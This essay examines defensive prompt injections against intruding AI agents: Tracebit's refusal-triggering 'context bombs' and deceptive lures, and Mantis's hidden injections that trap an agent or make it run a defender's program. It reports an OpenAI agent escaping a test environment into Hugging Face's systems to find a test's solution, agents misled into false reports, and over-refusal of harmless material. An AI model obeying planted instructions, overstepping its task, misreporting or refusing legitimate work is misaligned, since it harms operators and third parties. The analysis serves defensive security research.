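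Over 152 scored runs with five models, the average share of runs that reached full administrator access fell from 57 per cent to 5 per cent. Runs that also left a lasting way back in fell from 36 per cent to 1 per cent, and runs that completed any of the ten routes fell from 91 per cent to 15 per cent. Tracebit highlights these results for the individual models:

| Model | What the agent achieved | Clean account | With planted text |
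|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Full administrator access | 93% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Any attack route | 90% | 0% |
| GLM 5.2 | Full administrator access | 64% | 6% |
| DeepSeek 4 Pro | Any attack route | 100% | 13% |
| Kimi K2.6 | Any attack route | 80% | 22% |

The text was least effective against small thefts, because an agent could sometimes switch identities or read some protected data before it reached the decoy. More serious attacks nearly always required enough exploring to find the decoy. Every run that completed a route also set off the canary.

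### How much the result proves

These figures come from Tracebit, a vendor whose working paper ends with an invitation to buy canaries and which has since added context bombs to its product as an option. No independent team appears to have repeated the test. The drop in the averages is too large to be luck, but the zeros are less certain. If Tracebit divided its runs evenly, each model had about 15 in each condition, and an agent with a true success rate of 10% would still fail all 15 about a fifth of the time.

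The clean account also contained no decoys, so the July comparison can't separate the effect of the text from the effect of the canary that held it. A later Tracebit study suggests that the canary alone does little to stop agents. In its baseline, which used ordinary canaries, agents reached at least one objective in 70 of 71 runs, although some of the models and objectives differed from those in July.

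In June 2026, Cohen (2026), in *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, gave several models a malicious file that opened with text about classified weapons documents. Claude's safeguards blocked the analysis however he submitted the file. Gemini's blocked it when he called the model from a program, but not in the chatbot. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a local copy of Qwen read the whole file and identified the malware. The Claude and Gemini results support Tracebit's basic claim about those two models and are the closest thing to outside confirmation of it, though Cohen's task was much simpler.

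Tracebit's July tests did not include OpenAI's models, Anthropic's Fable and Mythos, or "abliterated" models, which have had their trained refusals removed. In *Prompt Injections for Defense*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) expects this gap to grow as more attackers run models locally without guardrails, since the planted text would then have no refusals to trigger. The results for Chinese models may be especially fragile because Tracebit obtained them through Chinese providers. If the providers' filters stopped the agents, an attacker could perhaps avoid those filters by running the same model elsewhere.

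The instructions to explore everything probably also made the planted text more effective. A red teamer following them will eventually open a decoy, but a thief who wants one customer list and knows where it is may never come across one.

The idea of planting text to trigger an agent's refusal probably predates Tracebit, which believes it was the first to put such text directly in the path of an attack. *AI Kill Switch for Malicious Web-based LLM Agents* (2025) had already proposed defensive prompts that activate a model's safety policy, so that an agent abandons a malicious task on the web. The short history in *Say Shibboleth* (2026) dates defensive injection to late 2024. One example from that year, *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker*, describes a system that can even take over the intruder's machine. Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky presented related defences at a leading security conference in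 *Cloak, Honey, Trap* (2025). Tracebit mainly added evidence that short strings can still work in the middle of a long attack.

### Making the attacker pay

In October Tracebit published a larger study, *Making attacking agents pay* (2026), with 773 runs and seven models. It did not try to repeat the July result, and its figures exclude refusals and provider blocks. It extends the name "context bomb" to nine kinds of lure that deceive an agent instead of making it refuse. One lure gives the agent layers of encryption to crack. With this lure in place, GLM 5.3 took 31 minutes to reach its first objective, up from four, but it reached it in all ten runs.

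All nine lures together had a much larger effect, and only 13 of 70 runs reached any objective. For six of the models, the cost of each objective rose from $1.33 to $31.10, mostly because agents failed more often. The bill for the model itself rose only 1.6 to 3.9 times. A criminal who expects to earn thousands from a break-in will hardly notice $31. Tracebit accepts that some attackers have plenty of time and money, and argues that keeping them from their objective matters most.

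The most effective lure Tracebit describes was a fake security report that labelled the real targets as canaries. With four of the models, it cut the number of runs that reached an objective from 39 out of 40 to two, because many agents believed the report and left the real targets alone. OpenAI's Astra was much harder to fool and still reached an objective in eight of its ten runs against all nine lures. Tracebit reports that more capable models are generally harder to deceive, and it expects its research to end up in models' training data.

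A false report raises an ethical problem that a refusal does not, because it leaves a plausible lie in the company's records. If the company hires an outside firm to test its security and the firm's agent finds the report, the agent may skip the real weaknesses and tell the firm that all is well. *Cloak, Honey, Trap* carries a similar risk, since *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) describes the lures in that paper as making an agent report incorrect findings to its operator. An agent that refuses to continue at least lets its operator know that something went wrong.

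### Whether defenders may borrow the method

Tracebit says it took its inspiration from criminals. In June 2025, Check Point's *In the Wild* described a piece of malware containing a message that told any AI tool examining it to report that it had found no malware. The message failed on both models that Check Point tested. Later malware, including the file Cohen studied, instead contained text meant to make the tool refuse to examine it. A context bomb uses the same tactic against an intruder's agent.

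The first argument for planting such text is that the company puts it in its own account, in a secret that no outsider has any business reading, so no forum or platform has to host it. The text also does no damage to the operator's machine. Unlike the commands to delete files that Google found on web pages, a refusal leaves the operator's files intact. The operator loses a run and can start another. The agent also came uninvited, whereas Zenity sought agents out by posting on Moltbook.

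The mildness matters more because the operator of an intruding agent is not always a criminal. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems, looking for the solution to a test it was supposed to solve. Happe, Cito and Wachter use this case in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) to show how unpredictable such agents are. They also point out that an injection in a web page can send a tester's agent to attack somebody else's site. Both operators would probably be glad to have their agents stopped, and neither would deserve to have a computer damaged.

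Someone who thinks defenders should never use attackers' methods could reply that this leaves out harm to anyone but the intruder. Cohen advises security teams to treat an attempted injection as a warning sign, and each legitimate use makes that sign less reliable. This objection would be strong if companies put context bombs in public web pages or in software that other people install, but very few outsiders' scanners will ever come across one in a private store of secrets.

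Planting the text may also be unnecessary. The owner controls the account, so a program could cancel the intruder's access key as soon as someone reads the canary. This would involve no injection and would work equally well on a model without guardrails. Eight minutes is ample time for a program to do this, though short for a person. However, the intruder may hold several keys, and cancelling one that a working service also uses could take that service down. The case for planting the text is therefore weak for a company that can safely cut off access automatically, but stronger for one that can't, at least until it has reorganized its keys so that it can.

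### Lawful agents that read the text

The argument that the agent came uninvited doesn't apply to agents that companies, or the contractors they hire, run in the companies' own cloud accounts. Tracebit answers that an intruder is more likely to list every secret and open the decoy, while an agent fixing a fault reads the secret it needs. This is probably true, but it doesn't mean the text will stop more intruders than lawful agents.

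Suppose the company that hosts the shop's booking software plants a context bomb in a decoy secret, and the text stops nine out of ten agents that read it, whoever runs them. The company's staff and contractors run agents in the account 24,000 times a year, and one run in 200 opens the decoy. Intruding agents get in twice a year and open it 95 per cent of the time. On average, the text would stop 108 staff and contractor runs a year and fewer than two intruding ones.

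| Invented figures for one year | Lawful agents | Intruding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 24,000 | 2 |
| Runs that open the decoy | 120 | 1.9 |
| Runs that the text stops | 108 | 1.7 |

An intruder is 190 times as likely as a lawful agent to open the decoy. But there are 12,000 lawful runs for every intrusion, so the text stops about 63 lawful agents for each intruder. Making the text more powerful would stop more of both, so it would not improve this ratio.

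The company might still think this worthwhile. If each interruption takes somebody 15 minutes, the total is 27 hours a year, and a single break-in could do far more harm. But an agent stopped halfway through moving the shop's bookings to a new database could leave Ines with neither database usable. The alerts would also be less effective, because about 120 of the year's 122 would be false, and staff who have dealt with a hundred false alerts may not hurry to the next. An ordinary canary would produce the same false alerts, but it would not interrupt anyone's work.

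Tracebit's strings can also stop agents doing innocent work. Tracebit first tried the strings on agents doing routine maintenance and kept the strings that made those agents stop. It did not measure how often such an agent would find the text in a real company.

Lawful operators could also come under suspicion. Happe and colleagues note that the major providers monitor their models' inputs and outputs for signs of abuse. A contractor whose agent reads a context bomb may therefore have a session on record that appears to involve a biological weapon. An employee in China could have politically forbidden text sent to a Chinese provider from his account. Tracebit does not discuss either possibility. Providers may be able to recognise easily what happened, but the person concerned would have to explain text he had never seen.

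The worst time for a lawful agent to stop is just after an attack. Investigators search the whole account, as an intruder does, so they are very likely to open the decoy or to give a model the intruder's logs with the planted text in them. Happe and colleagues report a similar obstacle at Hugging Face after the OpenAI agent broke in. The company's preferred model, Anthropic's Opus, refused to help with the investigation because of its cybersecurity safeguards, so the company had to use an open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run. A company that plants context bombs adds to the refusals its own investigators may face.

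Tracebit suggests choosing strings that affect only models the company doesn't use. A company whose staff use Claude could plant the Chinese political text and leave out the biological text. This protects its own agents but would not stop an intruder who also uses Claude, and Tracebit cites reports that criminals do. The company could instead deny its agents permission to read the decoy, but an intruder who stole one of those agents' keys couldn't read it either, so the text would not stop them.

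A better first step is to plant an ordinary canary for a month or two and count how often the company's own agents open it. If they never do, adding the text puts few people at risk, but if they open it every week, the company should fix their permissions first. It should also tell its staff and contractors that the account contains such text, and give them a person to call when an agent stops for no apparent reason. This would reveal the trap to an insider who wanted to attack the company, but the strings are public anyway.

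### Publishing the strings

Tracebit put its strings on GitHub and promised to add more as it finds them. This lets a small company use the defence for free and lets other researchers check whether the strings work. Tracebit also notes that the strings' subjects are unsurprising and that collections of sensitive prompts already existed.

The same list is useful to malware writers. Cohen's file shows that criminals knew the trick a month before Tracebit published, so Tracebit did not give them the idea, but it did the laborious testing for them. It discarded most of its candidates and kept short strings that still worked when surrounded by tens of thousands of tokens, which is roughly what a malware writer needs to hide one in a long file. The list also covers models that the criminals' text did not stop. DeepSeek read Cohen's file to the end, but Tracebit's political strings stopped most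 DeepSeek agents. A malware writer could now try adding one of those strings to the text about weapons.

The damage this does depends on the people running the scanners. Cohen recommends never counting a model's refusal as a pass, and instead sending the file to conventional analysis or to a person. The technical analysis quoted by Schneier (2026), in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis*, found that ordinary detection methods still worked on such malware, and that the danger was to tools that relied on a model first. A well-designed scanner would treat the text as evidence against the file, so the harm would fall on customers of badly designed scanners, who usually can't tell which kind they have.

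Happe and colleagues wrote their recommendations for people who build attacking agents, but they are also helpful for people who plant text. They favour research that helps defenders more than attackers, though they admit that the line between the two is unclear because good defences depend on understanding attacks. When research serves both sides, they want it to focus explicitly on defence and keep the attack components "behind structured access controls", meaning that people must apply to use them and the owner can see what users do with them. They also want authors to publish an assessment of whether attackers or defenders gain more, what safeguards exist and whether anyone could withdraw the material.

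Tracebit easily meets the first condition, since its purpose was plainly defensive. It did not restrict access to the strings, and nobody can recall a text file from GitHub once people have copied it. The working paper mentions that malware authors had used such strings before but doesn't consider whether they might use these.

The strings could not have stayed secret for long, however, because a context bomb works only if intruders read it. Each one that a company plants will sooner or later appear in an attacker's logs. Tracebit could have published its method and results at once, shared the strings with defenders who asked, and given the makers of security scanners a few weeks to test their products before releasing the list to everyone. Honest users would have had a short wait, but the scanners would have been better prepared by the time criminals had the strings.

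### How long the defence can last

A commenter on Schneier's blog predicted that context bombs would be very short-lived, because attackers would see in their logs where an agent had stopped and would add a filter. This seems right for the published strings, since a filter for a known phrase takes minutes to write. New strings would get past the filter until attackers had seen those too. Tracebit found that text in a simple encoding, which models readily decode, still worked in about 90 per cent of cases, but attackers can also decode the text before filtering it.

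Attackers could also teach their agents to avoid anything that looks like a decoy. *Say Shibboleth* cites work in which attacking agents skip machines they suspect of being traps. The October study suggests that defenders might gain from this. If an agent avoids everything that resembles a canary, a company can protect a real password by making it look like one. The company wouldn't need to interfere with the agent, but its staff would have to know which passwords were real.

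A more basic objection is that the defence relies on two faults that providers are trying to correct. Models refuse harmless text that resembles a dangerous request, and they follow instructions in material they were only supposed to read. Both faults hurt ordinary users. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces the first to wording that models learn from harmful examples during safety training, which leads them to reject innocent requests that share it. The research is meant to reduce such refusals, which would help Hugging Face's investigators but hurt anyone who depended on context bombs.

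Neither fault looks likely to disappear soon. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has warned that developers may never fully prevent prompt injection, according to Help Net Security's *“Context bombs” can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found*. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) found that agents whose models had been trained to resist prompt injection refused more harmless material and still let through 62 to 73 per cent of attacks. The defence could therefore work against some models for years. But its users would then have a reason to hope that repairs come slowly, which would make a company that uses it an awkward source of advice on how cautious models should be. Tracebit doesn't say in its paper whether it reported its strings to the providers whose models they stopped.

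Other defences work even if the agent doesn't refuse. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system that plants decoys in a web application and monitors which visitors take them. Once the system confirms that a visitor is an attacker, a router sends all the visitor's later requests to an isolated copy of the application, where a successful attack doesn't damage the real one. This works on models with or without guardrails, and agents that leave the decoys alone notice no difference. But a mistake could be harder to spot. If the router wrongly diverted a lawful agent, the agent might update Ines's bookings in the copy and report that it had finished.

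## Instructions that counterattack the intruder's machine

A context bomb only makes an intruding agent stop. Mantis, a defence published in 2024, can also make the agent hand over control of the machine it runs on. This is a form of hack-back, which means responding to an attack by reaching into the attacker's systems. US law largely forbids private companies to hack back, and the main moral argument for letting them do it is self-defence. That argument is much weaker if the machine belongs to someone other than the attacker, and a defender who has just caught an agent usually can't tell whose machine it is running on.

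### How Mantis works

*Hacking Back the AI-Hacker*, by Dario Pasquini, Evgenios Kornaropoulos and Giuseppe Ateniese, describes Mantis, a system that runs decoy services on the computer it protects. One decoy is a file server that accepts anonymous logins, and another is a web login page with a well-known programming fault. An attacking agent usually scans a machine for open services and starts with the one that looks easiest, so it tends to choose a decoy. Once the agent has logged in or exploited the fault, Mantis adds a prompt injection to the decoy's reply. Formatting codes hide the injection from a person viewing the reply in a terminal or browser.

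The defender chooses in advance what the injection will do. In the tarpit mode, it sends the agent into an endless fake file system, where every folder contains more folders with tempting names. Mantis keeps sending the agent messages that the data it needs must be somewhere inside. Mantis can also list thousands of folders at once, so that the agent's operator pays for the model to read them all.

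In the counterattack mode, the injection tells the agent to fetch a program from the defender and run it without inspecting it. The program opens a connection that lets the defender run commands on the agent's machine. Pasquini and colleagues suggest that the defender could then gather intelligence about the attacker, seize the machine or use it to enter the rest of the attacker's network.

### The 2024 results

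The researchers tested Mantis with PentestGPT, the only publicly available attacking tool of this kind they could find. PentestGPT normally tells a person what to do next, so they added a module that carried out its advice automatically. The agent ran on GPT-4 or GPT-4o and attacked three practice machines that the training company Hack The Box rates as very easy. It won a run if it found a secret file within 30 rounds. The defender won if the agent failed to find the file and fell for the chosen trap. The researchers ran each combination of machine, decoy, model and mode ten times.

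| Defence | Trap worked | Agent found the secret |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 58 of 60 runs |
| Tarpit | 107 of 120 runs | 12 of 120 runs |
| Counterattack | 117 of 120 runs | 3 of 120 runs |

Pasquini and colleagues claim a success rate of over 95 per cent. Their individual results add up to 224 of 240 runs, or 93 per cent, still a very large effect. Using easy targets also made the test harder for the defence, because an agent that can break into the real service in a few steps has less time to be distracted by a decoy.

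However, these 2024 results cover one attacking tool and two closely related models, and nobody had warned the agent about decoys. The paper acknowledges that attackers could tell their agents to avoid the published decoys or could filter out the stock phrases, but argues that they would then need a person to supervise the agent, making attacks slower and more expensive.

The evidence on newer models is indirect. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) used an automated attacker to try to extract secrets that GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were supposed to keep. All three revealed every secret, GPT-5.4 and Gemini within ten rounds. But that attacker could learn from its failures over hundreds of rounds, while a Mantis decoy has only a chance or two before the agent moves on. The study also tested whether the models would reveal secrets, not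 whether they would run a stranger's program.

Tracebit's lures resemble the tarpit more closely, since some were also meant to waste an agent's effort. OpenAI's Astra mostly overcame the lures, so a tarpit would probably hold the best current agents less reliably than it held GPT-4.

### Where American law draws the line

John Carlin, a former US Justice Department attorney, explains the law in Aspen Digital's *so you want to hack back*. Bruce Schneier quoted his conclusion in a November 2025 blog post, *On Hacking Back*. Carlin thinks purely defensive measures are lawful if they affect only the victim's own systems or data. But he thinks measures that enter or damage the attacker's systems are probably unlawful under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, unless the government authorises or oversees them.

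He applies this to eight tactics. A company may record the traffic on its own network, encrypt its files and set out decoys. It probably may not track an intruder with software that reports from the intruder's computer, wipe that computer or flood it with traffic. In *Cyber Offense*, Raghavan, Engelking and Tang (2026) give much the same rule of thumb, that defenders are generally safe inside their own network and take legal risks outside it.

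Unlike the counterattack, the tarpit fits fairly well on the lawful side, because its endless folders are on the defender's own system. Carlin thinks a company might have an argument if an intruder stole a booby-trapped file, since the intruder would have moved the file and the company would have sent it no commands afterwards. A defender using Mantis would have trouble making that argument, because Mantis tells the agent to run the program and then runs a test command on the other machine as soon as the connection opens.

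*Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* acknowledges that hack-back raises legal and ethical concerns, and cites them as a reason for offering the tarpit. The researchers ran their experiment responsibly, keeping the attacking agents in virtual machines without direct internet access, so no outsider was at risk. But they released Mantis as open-source software, and wrote little in their ethics statement about what a company should do before it turns on the counterattack against an agent it knows nothing about.

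### What changed in 2026

American politicians have repeatedly proposed allowing some private hacking, but they have not legalised automatic counterattacks. A bill to permit hack-back did not get past committee in 2017 or 2019, according to *Delegating Hacking Back*, a law journal article. Newer bills would revive letters of marque, the licences that once let private ships capture enemy vessels. Representative David Schweikert introduced a bill aimed at foreign scam centres in August 2025 (Combs 2026, *Modern-day privateers*). Senator Mike Lee and Representative Tim Burchett have since proposed another, which would let licensed hackers keep a share of what they seized. It went to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, according to KSL's *Mike Lee runs bill allowing American hackers to target foreign cyberthreats*.

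The White House went further on 12 August 2026 with a presidential memorandum creating a programme in which vetted companies may spy on foreign cybercriminals and disrupt their systems under contract to the government (Cooper and Chertoff, 2026, *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations*). The anti-hacking statute remains in force, and the programme relies on its exemption for authorised law-enforcement activity. No court has squarely decided whether that exemption protects a private contractor.

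The programme does not help a company that runs Mantis for itself. It requires an official to approve each operation in writing beforehand, whereas Mantis responds within seconds of a login. The programme also limits targets to foreign criminal groups, and a company that finds it has entered an American's system must stop and report the mistake. Mantis would normally be inside the machine before anyone knew whose it was. The memorandum also leaves state law, foreign law and lawsuits by third parties unresolved. Weinstein, Podair and Saini (2026) warn in *Immunity May Not Protect Gov't-Backed Cyber Operators* that even approved companies may lack immunity.

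### The case for self-defence

The law could be wrong. People may generally use force to protect themselves when a threat is immediate and the response is necessary and proportionate. A commenter on Schneier's post proposed similar conditions for hacking back, and added that the response should protect rather than punish and that the defender should be liable for foreseeable damage to others.

An attacking agent easily meets the first condition. Without Mantis, the agents in the 2024 experiment needed about six actions on average to break into a machine. An agent that has just exploited a decoy may turn to the real service next, as some agents did after failing to exploit the decoy.

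Necessity is much harder to show. The table misleadingly makes the counterattack look better than the tarpit at protecting the secret. Pasquini and colleagues treated the counterattack as complete once the connection worked, but somebody still has to use that connection to shut the agent down and stop the attack. With the tarpit, the agent had to stay trapped until the rounds ran out.

As with a context bomb, the defender may not need an injection, because a program could block the agent's address or disconnect the machine as soon as the agent takes the decoy. Blocking may not work for long, since the attacker can return from another address, but taking over one machine may have the same limitation if the attacker has several.

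The counterattack also does far more than an emergency requires. A defender who wants to stop the agent does not need to read the files on its machine or explore the network around it. These steps might identify the attacker, which is a legitimate aim, but that is investigation, not self-defence. They could also provoke retaliation. Raghavan and colleagues recall that hackers based in China flooded the FBI and its partners with traffic during one takedown, and stopped only when they realised whom they were attacking. A private company could not expect attackers to back down on learning its identity.

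Mantis can deliver any program the agent will run, so a defender could choose a milder one that only ends the agent's process and opens no connection. This would be much easier to justify than taking control of the machine. But the program would still run on a machine the defender cannot identify, and stopping the agent abruptly could interrupt something the machine's owner needs.

### Whose machine it is

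Pasquini and colleagues argue that a visitor who exploits a decoy has probably revealed malicious intent. This argument is reasonable for the faulty login page but weaker for the file server, because many public file servers deliberately accept anonymous logins. A program that catalogues such servers could trigger the injection without breaking into anything. The file server was also the decoy on which the counterattack worked every time.

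Even clear evidence of an attack doesn't show who owns the attacking machine. Suppose a criminal takes over the computer in Ines's bicycle shop, installs an agent on it and sends the agent to attack a hotel chain. The hotel chain's copy of Mantis catches the agent and opens a connection to the shop's computer. Although Ines has attacked nobody, a second intruder can now read her customers' letters and perhaps reach her other machines.

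Her situation would not be unusual. Raghavan and colleagues report that sophisticated attackers routinely work through other people's servers, cloud accounts and personal devices. Another reader of Schneier's post asked what would happen if a defender shut down a hijacked computer that was managing a crucial hospital system.

Mantis does have one advantage over older kinds of hack-back. A defender who traces an attack to an internet address may find only a hijacked relay. An injection passes back through the relay to the agent, so the program runs wherever the agent runs its commands. If the criminal had used Ines's computer only to forward traffic, the counterattack would have missed her and reached his machine. It reaches hers if the agent runs there, or if it runs elsewhere but executes its commands on her computer. The defender can't reliably tell from the traffic which case applies.

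The tarpit can affect bystanders too, though much less severely. If the agent is using a stolen account with a model provider, the account's owner may be billed for the thousands of useless folders it reads. A defender can avoid most of this by limiting the number of folders and cutting the agent off after a while.

The agent may also belong to a hired tester, whose tools can be vulnerable to similar attacks. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning (2025) attacked CAI, an open-source framework that security professionals use to find weaknesses. Mayoral-Vilches works for Alias Robotics, which develops CAI. A hostile web server answered CAI's agents with hidden instructions, many of them to open the same kind of connection that Mantis tries to obtain. The attacks succeeded in 128 of 140 attempts on unprotected agents, after about 20 seconds on average. This is the closest thing to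 a test of Mantis's counterattack on a 2025 tool.

Suppose the hotel chain hires a security firm to attack its systems without warning the staff who defend them, as companies often do to test their response. Although the firm has permission to exploit the decoy, the hotel has no permission to enter the firm's computer, which may contain notes on weaknesses at other clients, such as a bank and a hospital. Anyone at the firm watching the terminal would not see the instruction, because Mantis hides it.

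None of the 140 attacks on CAI succeeded with new safeguards in place. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning designed the safeguards with these attacks in mind, and they warn that new capabilities could create ways around them. Criminals can install safeguards too, or run their agents in sealed containers with nothing of value inside, so the counterattack will tend to catch careless operators, who may include overworked testers as well as amateur thieves.

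An agent may also have strayed outside its task, like the OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face was entitled to stop it whatever its operator had intended, just as people may defend themselves against a sleepwalker who attacks them. However, most of the reasons for seizing an attacker's machine apply only if its owner is guilty. Someone could exploit this by planting an injection that sends a lawful tester's agent to a server running Mantis, so that the server's owner breaks into the innocent tester's computer.

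More careful investigation would reduce these mistakes, but it takes time, and attackers can interfere with it. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) tested whether text planted in a company's logs could mislead the model the company used to analyse them. With GPT-4o mini and no special precautions, the planted text succeeded in about 27 per cent of cases on average. The strictest safeguards reduced this to about 12 per cent. The text was meant to hide an attack, but an intruder could try the same method to blame someone else.

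### When there is no time to call the police

Defenders can reasonably reply that no police force or court can respond quickly enough to stop an agent that may need less than a minute to do its damage. *Delegating Hacking Back* argues that companies hit by ransomware have few options beyond paying, closing down or reporting to overburdened agencies. One of Schneier's readers, who had worked in security for over 20 years, recalled crashing a router that served the machine controlling a botnet. He believed that no police force would have helped and still thought his response proportionate, though he admitted that somebody might have lost the router as a result.

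Lack of time is a good reason to let software stop an agent automatically, but a poor reason to let it enter the agent's machine, because a defender who has no time to call the police also has no time to find out whose machine it is. Trapping the agent or cutting it off ends the emergency, at least for the moment. Ines's computer is still infected, but the defender has done nothing further to it and can ask her internet provider to warn her.

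The defender can then pursue the attacker through the courts. In 2020 Microsoft obtained an emergency court order to disable the servers that controlled Trickbot, a large malware operation. In September 2025 it used another to seize 338 websites belonging to a password-stealing service. Such orders require investigation and expensive lawyers, so they are of little use to a small business, but a provider like Microsoft can act for thousands of small customers at once. A court's approval doesn't guarantee that a takedown will affect only the attacker. IR Global's *Is The Cyber Posse A Good Idea?* (2026) notes that Microsoft was criticized for harming innocent third parties in a court-approved takedown in 2013. But a court can examine the evidence first, and the people affected know whom to hold responsible.

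A few emergencies might justify more. Suppose an agent is switching off equipment in a hospital that can't disconnect the system without endangering patients, and every attempt to trap or block the agent has failed. Sending an instruction that only ended the agent's process could be morally defensible, even if the agent was running on a bystander's computer, provided that the hospital reported what it had done and paid for any damage. The hospital could not count on the instruction to work, because an agent that has already ignored one injection may well ignore another.
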